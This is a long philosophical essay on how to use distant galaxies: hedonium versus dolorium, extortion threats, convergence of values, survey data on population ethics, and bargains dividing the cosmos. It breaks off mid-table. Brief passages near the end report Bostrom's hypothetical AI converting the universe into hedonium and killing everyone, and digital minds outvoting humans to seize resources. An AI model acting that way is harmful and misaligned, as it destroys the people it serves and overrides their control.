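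Vinding considers the objection that his argument works equally well in reverse. If pleasure is not the opposite of pain, then pain is not the opposite of pleasure, and we might as well start by assuming that pleasure is worth creating. He accepts the first part but thinks that suffering has an urgency which missing pleasure lacks. *Suffering is bad* (2023), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defends the related claim that anyone who fully understood another person's suffering could only be against it. A defender of hedonium could similarly say that anyone who fully understood joy would be for it. But being glad that joy exists is different from thinking that something has gone wrong wherever it doesn't.

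The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* compares the failure to create unneeded happiness to a victimless crime. This goes further than neutrality about creating happy people. If new pleasure counts for nothing and new pain counts against a future, a galaxy where anyone feels pain is worse than an empty one, however happy its other inhabitants are.

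The *Reply* accepts that death probably affected our ancestors' reproduction more than any single success did, but denies that this explains the preference for reducing suffering. Some people still give suffering priority when they compare it with a pleasure that seems clearly more intense. Shulman had predicted that a person who had felt both extremes would give less weight to suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that most of us have also never felt anything close to the worst suffering, so our inexperience could bias us in either direction. We may also have what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an "existence bias", an evolved urge to continue existing almost no matter what, which would make us too ready to believe that happiness compensates for pain.

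These arguments about bias roughly cancel, since nobody can measure either bias. The *Reply* is stronger on who gets the compensation. Shulman imagined pleasures so intense that, combined with great pains, they would be "satisfying on balance". One person who felt both could make that judgement for themselves. With hedonium and dolorium, however, different minds feel the pleasure and the pain, and the minds in pain gain nothing from bliss elsewhere.

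Philosophers who reject such trades also face difficult cases. Gustafsson objected that negative utilitarianism would allow torture to remove enough tiny pains. The Center for Reducing Suffering replied that classical utilitarianism allows torture to create enough tiny pleasures, which the Center considers worse. Gustafsson denies that the cases are parallel. A civilisation that accepted some dolorium in order to fill the universe with faint contentment would be making the trade the Center objects to, on the largest possible scale.

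### What one per cent of dolorium does

Suppose a civilisation spends 99% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium, and that *H* equals *D*. On a scale where a universe of pure hedonium scores 100 and an empty one scores zero, the score of this civilisation's universe depends on how many units of pleasure it takes to make up for one unit of pain.

| Weight of a unit of pain | Score with 1% dolorium | Share of dolorium at which an empty universe is equally good |
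|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 − 1 = 98 | 50% |
| 10 | 99 − 10 = 89 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 99 − 1,000 = −901 | 0.1% |

In a footnote, MacAskill makes the same calculation with pain weighted 100 times as heavily as pleasure, which puts the score just below zero. Someone who cares ten times as much about pain as about pleasure can therefore still want the galaxies filled, but someone who cares 1,000 times as much should much prefer to leave them empty.

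Facts about energy matter here as much as values do. If dolorium yielded ten times as much pain per joule as hedonium yields pleasure, a person with a weight of 10 would reach a score of −1. Knutsson pointed out that two utilitarians who disagree about trading hedonium against dolorium may differ in their values, or only in their beliefs about the technology.

The share of energy that produces pleasure matters too. If 90% goes to things that involve neither pleasure nor pain, 9% to hedonium and 1% to dolorium, the three scores become 8, −1 and −991. Now a weight of 10 is enough to make the empty universe better.

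Some philosophers hold that no amount of pleasure can outweigh suffering. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, Clark Wolf thinks that pleasure has positive value but cannot cancel out pain. On that view, more hedonium is good but does not make up for dolorium.

People who give pain a very high weight also have reason to be wary of flourishing civilisations. At a weight of 1,000, if only pleasure and pain count, a life is worth creating only if it contains more than 1,000 units of pleasure for each unit of pain. Few human lives can be that good. Hedonium is designed to contain no pain, so it may be the safer of the two ways to fill a galaxy, provided it works and nobody makes dolorium in response.

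### Threats

A civilisation that wanted only pleasure would never choose to make dolorium, but its rivals might, because anyone who cares about pleasure and pain can be threatened with it. Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, observed that rivals could extort resources from powerful hedonists by threatening "supertorture". If nobody powerful cared about pain, such threats would be useless, but then nobody powerful would want hedonium either. So the futures with a lot of hedonium are also the most likely to contain a lot of dolorium.

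Another commenter asked whether threats of torture would be more common than promises of pleasure. How often each succeeds also matters. Someone who gets resources by promising hedonium must make it to keep the promise, but a threat produces dolorium only if the victim refuses and the threatener goes ahead, perhaps to make later threats believable. The amount of dolorium therefore depends heavily on how often threats fail, which nobody can now estimate.

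Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates the problem with Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Ordinary trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off by their own standards.

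Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good. MacAskill is less worried about these possibilities, because for the same sacrifice she can usually put more pressure on Bob by threatening harm. He also doubts that law can solve the problem. Legal systems forbid threats of violence, but they let Bob ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her. No legal system has yet drawn a line that excludes every threat that would destroy value, and MacAskill takes this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

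Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. If the people with the best values are also the least willing to threaten others, they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. If carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources, Forethought considers a mostly great future likely on only one of the kinds of moral view it examines. On that kind of view, value has an upper limit that applies after the bad is subtracted from the good, and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

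Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) returns to the subject because people who pool resources for something they all value may also make it easier for others to threaten them all with something they all dislike. It concludes that cooperation would probably still leave the targets better off by their own standards, but that people who care most about preventing bad outcomes might not be better off, because they would bear the risk and get less of the benefit.

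An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose galaxy owners who act separately put 10% of their energy into hedonium and the rest into things without pleasure or pain. If they cooperate, they put 99% into hedonium, but rivals make threats and carry some out, which turns the last 1% into dolorium. For someone who weights pain and pleasure equally, cooperation raises the score from 10 to 98. If pain counts 10 times as much as pleasure, the score still rises, to 89. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the score falls to −901. Cooperation stops being an improvement when pain counts 89 times as much. Forethought's judgement therefore depends on executed threats staying rare and on most people not giving pain an extreme weight.

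The Center on Long-Term Risk, which is concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is working on ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. It calls them safe Pareto improvements, meaning changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. One example is a surrogate goal. A group that dreads dolorium might commit to treating the loss of some worthless object as equally bad. Its enemies could then threaten the object instead of threatening to create dolorium, and if negotiations failed, destroying it would hurt nobody. The scheme would prevent suffering, but the group would still have to make the same concessions as before. It also works only if the enemies believe the commitment and haven't already committed to threatening something worse.

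Leaving galaxies empty would not protect a civilisation from threats. Someone whose only goal is to prevent suffering would give up almost anything to stop others from making dolorium, which makes them an ideal target for threats. Anyone could also make dolorium in an unguarded galaxy, so a civilisation that wanted the universe to stay empty might have to send machines to every galaxy to keep others out.

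### The cosmos as a nature preserve

Conservationists have so far argued mainly about the solar system. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) describes how they have extended environmental ethics to lifeless worlds. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed "planetary parks", arguing partly that other worlds may have value apart from any human purpose. Woodruff Sullivan would forbid physical or biological harm to any planetary body. He follows the philosopher Holmes Rolston in regarding each one as a "project" of nature that people can spoil but cannot replace.

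Sullivan adds that we lack the wisdom to improve a planet, and that we learn more by watching nature's experiments than by running irreversible ones of our own. This is a good reason to avoid contaminating Mars while scientists look for life there, but a weak reason to preserve whole galaxies, because scientists could learn most of what they wanted from a sample. The claim that every planet is valuable in itself goes much further, because it implies that the loss increases with each planet dismantled. Turning a galaxy into hedonium might then destroy billions of irreplaceable things, and filling it with flourishing societies might do nearly as much damage.

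Likavčan rejects the picture of space as a wilderness that humans enter from outside. Samples that spacecraft have brought back from other bodies suggest that the building blocks of life came from space, so he prefers to see the solar system as a construction site that includes the Earth and everything living on it. On this view, conservation is one form of construction, and people should choose it for particular purposes rather than as an absolute duty. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human influence is harmful simply because it is human. But it doesn't show that barren planets lack value, since a part of nature can still destroy something precious, as a forest fire does.

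Forethought's 2026 paper assigns "zero value" to large nature preserves in space and favours people using the resources for themselves. This is a moral judgement, and the paper gives no argument for it. *Convergence and Compromise* is more cautious and allows that nature or beauty might be valuable without being good for anyone.

Others would leave most of the solar system alone for purely practical reasons. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity use at most one eighth of the system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. One eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is still more than a million times the Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore. But an economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles every 20 years. It would reach the one-eighth limit after about 400 years and would then need only three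 more doublings, or 60 years, to use up everything. Elvis and Milligan want people to agree on the limit early, before anyone has an interest in breaking it.

Their argument doesn't extend to distant galaxies, because expansion through space cannot stay exponential for long. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, settlers who spread outwards at a constant speed occupy a volume that grows with the cube of time. When they have filled one eighth of the region they can reach, they are halfway to its edge. If the whole journey takes ten billion years, they have another five billion to decide whether to stop.

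## Would people come to value the same thing?

A civilisation that decides to fill its galaxies still has to choose what to fill them with. The choice would be easy if everyone who thought about it for long enough came to want the same thing, and some philosophers argue that they would all want pleasure.

### Pleasure as something anyone can observe

Rawlette (2023) argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that we learn what goodness is by feeling it. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. The scientist can describe the colours, sounds and smells, but finds two further qualities that only the words "good" and "bad" describe accurately. If Rawlette is right, anyone who has felt pleasure has observed a moral fact, and people who disagree about everything else share this evidence.

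The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't mean pleasantness, because "Is pleasure good?" is an open question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" is not. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open because a pleasure can have bad effects or come from a bad character. She accepts that even a torturer's enjoyment is good in itself, though it can't make up for the far greater harm done by the disposition to enjoy torture. She thinks the question is no longer open once we ask only about the feeling.

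Christine Korsgaard objects that pain is less horrible if you lie down and stop fighting it, so its badness seems to depend on your attitude. Rawlette points to patients who still feel the sensation of an injury after taking morphine, or after certain brain operations, but no longer feel that it is bad. She infers that badness is a feeling of its own, which normally accompanies the sensation.

She also describes Paul Brand's work with leprosy patients who had lost the ability to feel pain in their hands and feet. Brand made gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients when they were damaging a finger or toe, but the patients ignored the warnings. When his team made the warning hurt in a part of the body that still had feeling, the patients preferred to switch it off.

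Those patients cared about their own pain. To want hedonium, people must also value pleasure in minds they will never meet, and value it above anything else they could make. Rawlette argues that pain doesn't feel like a reason for only the sufferer to act, and that if a person is just a web of connected experiences, there is no deep reason to favour one's own. Her argument is much weaker on whether pleasure matters above everything else. People can't learn whether knowledge or friendship is also good by feeling that pleasure is, since nobody would expect to detect their value as a sensation.

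Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, offer another defence of concern for strangers. Evolution would have given us some moral beliefs, such as the conviction that your own children come first, whether or not they were true, so our holding them is poor evidence for them. Universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally, is harder to explain by evolution, because sacrificing your own interests to help strangers usually reduces your chances of leaving descendants. Singer and de Lazari-Radek suggest that people accept the principle because they have grasped a truth by reason.

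Roger Crisp objects that evolution would produce care for relatives rather than egoism. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that looking after yourself nearly always helps you to leave descendants, so evolution explains egoism much better than it explains benevolence. They consider their argument persuasive but not decisive.

Even if this argument succeeds, it supports benevolence but gives no reason to value pleasure. Singer and de Lazari-Radek treat hedonism as a separate premise, because the principle of benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Evolution also easily explains why pleasure appeals to us, since animals that enjoyed food and sex left more offspring. A hedonist therefore has to rely on Rawlette's claim that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly, rather than through an intuition that evolution might have given us.

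Singer and de Lazari-Radek follow the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in defining pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings, when they have it, at least implicitly recognise as desirable. Given that definition, it is hardly surprising that everyone values pleasure. But two kinds of mind could agree that pleasure is good while finding entirely different feelings desirable, and they would then want to build different things.

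If Rawlette is right, selfish people might also converge, because each would seek the best experiences for themselves and learn which ones were best by having them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, says this argument has some merit but warns against confidence in it. A human might not be able to have the very best experiences and remain human, just as a bat couldn't understand human life and remain a bat. If so, nobody would have a selfish reason to produce those experiences.

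### What most people already want

People seem more likely to come to value a flourishing civilisation than hedonium, because people of very different outlooks already want health, freedom and happiness. Many of their moral disagreements are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Values have also moved in a common direction, since societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge work, according to the World Values Survey.

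Evidence about people's priorities also suggests that they value a mixture of goods. In a study whose abstract appeared on the technology news site Slashdot, researchers used surveys to estimate how much people value improvements in different aspects of their lives. They concluded that current theories may put too much weight on happiness and life satisfaction, and too little on family wellbeing, financial security and health.

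People want financial security mostly for what it makes possible, however, and MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their reply from this point. Rival theories of wellbeing recommend much the same means, but the ideal lives under each theory differ more once technology has made those means abundant. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two moral views, each with a list of improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists start with curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Much further down, the lists diverge, and a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other.

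Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The owner of a distant galaxy would have fewer neighbours pressing them to conform.

The historical trend towards liberal values may not last. It could be an accident of which countries industrialised first, or depend on an economy that needs human labour. We also judge the trend by the values it has given us. A total utilitarian might see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, because the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

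### Where reflection might lead

Most people have reflected little on ethics, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same starting point. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Future people's views could likewise move much further apart, since they could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training. But walkers who start far apart get closer together if they head for the same mountain. Whether reflection brings people together depends on whether anything in ethics draws them toward the same view.

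MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people are more likely to come to share moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but they doubt that people would act on them, since the truth may seem alien. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, as many of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Others hold that people can believe an act is wrong without being averse to it, in which case they may learn the truth and carry on as before. For example, someone buying a partner's birthday present may suspect that countless years of reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

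Good arguments might not bring people to value the same thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The example is less discouraging than they intend, because people did eventually come to care about online privacy, and the owners of galaxies would have far longer than 4,500 years to change their minds, unless someone had fixed the decision early.

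If moral realism is false, motivation is less of a problem. On one common anti-realist view, what is best by your standards is whatever you would want after reflecting in a way you endorse. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that reflection would leave too many "free parameters", or choices that nothing forces people to make the same way. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best. Other people must also choose a theory of wellbeing, decide whether nature or beauty counts, set exchange rates between goods, and pick a formula for how value grows with quantity. They also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first impressions and how far from their present views they are willing to end up.

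The chance of complete agreement falls quickly as such choices accumulate. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of twenty independent questions, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all twenty. This matters a great deal if a near miss loses most of the value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in *No Easy Eutopia*. The disagreement would be tolerable if someone who agreed with you on eighteen questions would still make a galaxy that you considered 80% as good as your own choice. Most of the pessimism depends on the harsher assumption, for which there is little evidence.

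MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that humans would agree with one another while other kinds of mind reached different views. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many questions, so anything strong enough to unite humanity would probably sway aliens and AI systems too.

These arguments are against the idea that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. A consensus good requires much less, because everyone only has to value it a little. Two people who disagree about the best use of a galaxy might each consider the other's choice better than nothing, and the arguments don't rule that out.

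### MacAskill's estimate

When MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then settled on 5–10% after analysing them in more depth. The essay's most hopeful argument is that a minority with the right values might be enough. If some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, still hold those values after reflection, they could trade with people who want other things. Concentrated power, poor collective decisions and threats could all prevent this.

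The estimate is an average over possible futures. It would be 7% both if every future achieved 7% of what was possible and if there were a 7% chance of a perfect future and a 93% chance of a worthless one.

In an online question-and-answer session, *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that small percentages can make a future sound barren. He said a world with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than ours, and its joy and discovery would be real. He also said that some people have reason to be more optimistic than the estimate suggests. Some need only their own part of the universe to be as they want it and the rest to be free of horrors. Others have goals that require very little by the standards of the people who will control most resources.

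### What people say about happy lives and large populations

Psychologists have asked people today some of the relevant questions, though they cannot survey people who have reflected for a million years. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with a total of 5,776 participants in the United States.

In one of them, 157 people imagined a world of a million inhabitants whose lives were exactly neutral. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, they rated adding one extremely happy person 5.06 on average and adding one extremely unhappy person 3.08. Another 369 people gave similarly balanced answers, both for an empty world and for one with ten billion inhabitants. On average, the participants did not share Narveson's view that creating happy people is morally neutral.

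People weighed happiness and unhappiness less evenly when judging whole populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people about worlds containing both extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, like being tortured. On average, participants thought such a world needed about 75% happiness to be better than nothing. When the happiness and unhappiness were mild and described as equally intense, the average fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%.

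*Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* criticises MacAskill for reporting only the symmetrical judgements, which came from one particular question. The criticism seems fair. People also became more demanding when they imagined creating the world themselves. In a pilot study with 172 participants, the median respondent would push a button that created ten generally suffering people only if it also created at least 1,000 generally happy ones. If that ratio reflected the weight the median respondent really gives to suffering, they should consider a galaxy of 99% hedonium and 1% dolorium slightly worse than an empty one.

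The answers about population size are the most relevant to galaxies. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to imagine civilisations with several Earth-like planets, no overcrowding, and lives "filled with bliss and joy". Participants preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million, about that of a large city. Anyone who meant that as a final judgement about how much good the universe should contain would have no reason to want a second galaxy.

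Many of them probably didn't mean it that way. Some mentioned overcrowding in their comments even though the instructions had ruled it out. The instructions also left open whether other people existed elsewhere. A commenter on *The long term future*, an attitude survey posted on the EA Forum, also said that many people who preferred a smaller civilisation would not accept the question's stipulations, and suggested comparing two billion people with three billion instead.

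Another experiment tested whether thinking harder changes people's answers. Participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100, the greatest happiness imaginable, with larger, less happy ones. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely choose the 1,000 people) to 7 (definitely choose the larger civilisation), with 4 meaning that the two were equally good.

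| Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved people towards the total view, but not far. Even the group told to reflect leaned towards a thousand people at +100 over a billion at +50, although the billion would have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. The group was also only following an instruction in an online survey that paid 45 cents. The result is some evidence of which way people first move when they reflect, but it tells us very little about where they would stop.

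In the final experiment, participants held views that are hard to reconcile. They tended to prefer 1,000 extremely happy people to the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were only mildly happy. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it was good for such less happy people to exist, participants on average said yes. Someone who noticed the conflict would have to give up one of these judgements, and we can't tell from the survey which it would be. Participants were also far from agreeing with one another. When the extra people were only mildly happy or mildly unhappy, 40% gave the answer most favourable to average wellbeing and 7% the answer most favourable to the total.

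Surveys that ask about the far future more directly have other weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute asked in its *Superintelligence survey* what a future civilisation should strive for, but anyone who visited the website could answer, so the respondents were people already interested in the subject. *Who Cares About The Future?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports its author's polls on what people most try to promote with their actions. In 2,932 responses, "deep values" came second, intellectual opinions third, moral norms fifth, family eighth and DNA eleventh. Blog readers are not typical of humanity, but if other people have similar priorities, many galaxy owners would want to spread their own convictions, which differ far more than people's wishes for health or comfort do.

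### Attitudes to digital minds

Minds in distant galaxies might well be digital, and people disagree about whether such minds would matter. In the discussion of Dickens's essay, Manheim guessed that most people would deny that a simulation matters or be unsure. In 2025, 67 people with relevant expertise gave forecasts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, and they disagreed about whether those systems' welfare would be positive or negative overall. The group may have included too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

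These are partly disagreements about facts. Mariko Nakano-Okuno doubted that the feelings of insects or fish belonged to the ultimate good, because she couldn't imagine having them. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied that hedonism claims only that if a creature feels pleasure, its pleasure has value. Which creatures feel pleasure is a scientific question. Similarly, two people could agree completely about the value of pleasure but disagree about whether a galaxy of machines would feel any. Better evidence about consciousness might therefore greatly change the results of a poll that showed little concern for digital minds, even if nobody's values changed.

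### Who would make room for the happiest beings

Dickens is more pessimistic than MacAskill. He expects Welfareans, the beings he imagines as having the highest welfare, to get so little of the universe that the future will be less than 1% as good as it could be. He considered seizing resources for them but expected that a correct ethics would include a rule against taking "other people's stuff". He also joked that only about three people would care enough to join him, and admitted that his idea of a Welfarean might be wrong.

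A commenter called MHR was more hopeful. MHR thought the question made sense only if moral facts exist, people can discover them, and the discoveries influence what people do. If those conditions hold, more intelligence and more time for research should bring society closer to the truth, and Welfareans would gain advocates, as women, gay people and people of colour did after starting with very few.

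In their discussion of moral progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse identify an important weakness in the comparison, which is that those groups protested, organised and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and beings who don't exist yet are even worse placed. By 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. MHR conceded that advocates had failed to prevent the growth of factory farming, and recommended keeping humanity's options open so that moral progress has time to happen.

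Another commenter, Brody McManus, expected people to become more like Welfareans themselves. He would seriously consider taking a safe treatment that made every pleasant experience somewhat more pleasant, and presumably many others would too. This is one of the more believable routes to a happier future because it requires no concern for strangers. But McManus thought people would probably stop short of becoming Welfareans unless someone deliberately steered the process. Wanting more pleasure for oneself also gives nobody a reason to create new minds in an empty galaxy.

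Some people would oppose Welfareans even if they fully understood them. Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must be recognisably human in its values. To people with this view, a future run by very different successors might seem empty, however much moral reflection went into it. Others think the opposite, that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Moorhouse sees some room for compromise between the two groups.

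Dickens's forecast also depends on looking mainly at the enthusiasts. If one galaxy owner in a thousand gives everything to Welfareans, Welfareans get 0.1% of the galaxies. If the other 999 care about Welfareans only slightly and each give 2%, together they give about twenty times as much as the one enthusiast.

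## Dividing the galaxies between rival goods

People who disagree about the best use of a galaxy may never need to agree, since there are billions of galaxies to share. They could make a moral trade, an exchange that people with different moral views each consider an improvement by their own standards. Ord (2015) introduced the term in *Moral Trade* with the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty. Paul gives up meat in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to charities that fight poverty. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but both think the trade makes the world better.

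With galaxies, the simplest trade is a division in which each side takes the ones that matter most to it.

### The Milky Way reserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered building an AI that would do whatever is objectively right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI might convert the whole accessible universe into hedonium, probably killing everyone.

Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way, where people and animals could thrive for billions of years, and devoting a hundred billion other galaxies to pleasure. He reasoned that this would sacrifice much less human wellbeing than devoting every galaxy to pleasure, while achieving nearly as much good proportionally. He was inclined to prefer this plan even though the supposed true morality would forbid it, and he thought this preference was consistent with giving morality great weight.

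The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees, pointing out in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that the two plans differ only in what happens to the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. The reserve might support 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings where hedonium could have supported 10<sup>45</sup> happier ones. Excusing that loss because the rest of the universe is full of bliss seems to him like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but doubts that someone who chose it would be placing great weight on morality.

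For a hedonist who accepts the total view, Häggström is right that the loss is a whole galaxy of bliss, however many other galaxies there are. But proportions do matter if the hedonist isn't sure of getting the universe, so the reserve makes more sense as a bargain than as a moral ideal. The Milky Way is one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so conceding it would be worthwhile if that raised the chance of getting the others by even one in ten billion. A participant in *Superintelligence 24*, a 2015 reading group on LessWrong, similarly thought people would be more likely to build such an AI successfully if they could keep part of their own galaxy.

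### Beings that gain more from the same resources

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) proposes a division for a different reason. It defines a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The term is a more neutral name for Nozick's "utility monster", which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose.

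"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. They might copy themselves quickly, need few resources to live, think thousands of times faster than humans, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. They might also have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. The argument doesn't depend on hedonism, since a digital mind could also have more knowledge, deeper friendships and more ambitious projects than any human. Someone who rejects hedonium in favour of flourishing may therefore still face a strong case for giving the galaxies to beings unlike us.

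These advantages would leave humans much worse off under ordinary principles of fairness. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would support 120 times as much life if it went to digital minds. As the digital population grew, an equal basic income could fall below what a human needs to survive. A simple utilitarian would give the super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful.

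Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may also be over 90% as good as giving humans everything. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each of eight billion people nearly five trillion watts, about 475 million times what an American uses today. If the split covered all 20 billion galaxies, humans would get two million of them.

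Keeping that share may be harder than agreeing on it, because digital minds could outvote humans and take it. One solution would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering a mind's loyalties like this is acceptable, since many people would object to doing it to a child. They also note, in defence of privileges for humans, that societies already protect minorities who are costly to support, including the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family.

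### Ordinary wants nearby and exotic ones far away

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents the Milky Way division as a trade between groups. If most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians everything else, leaving both with nearly the best future they could have. This could work even if the utilitarians were a small minority, because they want things that the majority hardly value. Forethought compares them to a rich collector who acquires most of the known Roman coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait while owning only a small fraction of the world's wealth.

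Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) extends this into a series of shells around the Earth. "Mundane" values, such as enjoying parties and raising children, need only human-scale resources and concern the near future. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are satisfied further by more resources and weigh all times equally. The innermost shell would resemble today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people would live for centuries, then have mechanical bodies, then inhabit virtual worlds. The outermost shells would contain minds optimised for welfare and, finally, matter optimised for some value, perhaps with nobody to experience anything.

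Nardo would also put firewalls between the shells, so that people in the inner ones could find meaning in ordinary life without knowing what lay beyond. This fits badly with the idea of a bargain, because people who don't know about the outer shells can't check whether anyone is keeping the agreement.

Nardo illustrates the bargain with a small model. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the share of distant resources that does. Mundane values then receive

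100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*),

and exotic values receive

*x* + 100*y*.

Each side values its preferred kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind. The main possibilities are:

| Division | *x* | *y* | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic values get everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| Equal split of both kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane near, exotic far | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
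| Exotic near, mundane far | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the two sides start from an equal split, each gains 49.5 from the stratified division. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, selects the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. For the stratified division, that product is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. Moving 1% of the nearby resources to exotic values would change the gains to 48.5 and 49.51, lowering the product to about 2,401. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each side the same proportion of its largest possible gain, and it also selects the stratified division.

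Both sides can gain from a trade even if they start with unequal shares. If exotic values start with 2% of all resources, the initial payoffs are 98.98 for mundane values and 2.02 for exotic values. Both do better with 100 each, and the Nash solution still gives exotic values all the distant resources. If exotic values start with less than about 1%, mundane values would lose by giving up all the distant resources, though both sides could still gain from a smaller transfer.

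### Where the 5% comes from

Nardo gives stratified utopia a probability of about 5%, based on four premises:

| Premise | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values dominate, with comparable influence | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | The two still want different resources at the time of the division | 45% |
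| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the four probabilities, which Nardo calls "naive multiplication", gives 5.06%. This is legitimate if the premises are independent, or if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The premises don't look independent. If values change slowly, for example, the two sides are more likely to want different resources when they divide them and to keep to the division afterwards. If the chance of persistence were 60% in worlds where the other three premises hold, the answer would be 10%. Without knowing how the premises are related, we can infer from the four figures only that the probability is between zero and 30%.

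"Comparable influence" is also a stricter condition than the bargaining model needs, since 2% was enough there. But 75% for efficient allocation seems high. Nardo expects even a war to produce roughly the right division, because each side would fight hardest for the resources it valued most. One commenter expected the winner to take everything, which seems at least as likely. Another complaint in the comments was that Nardo had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to reasons for expecting it. Nardo accepted this and gave a range of 5–10%.

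### If ordinary people also want more

The bargain depends on mundane values caring little about distant galaxies. If they care more, the same division becomes much less attractive to them:

| Value to the mundane side of all nearby and all distant resources | Equal split | Stratified division |
|---|---|---|
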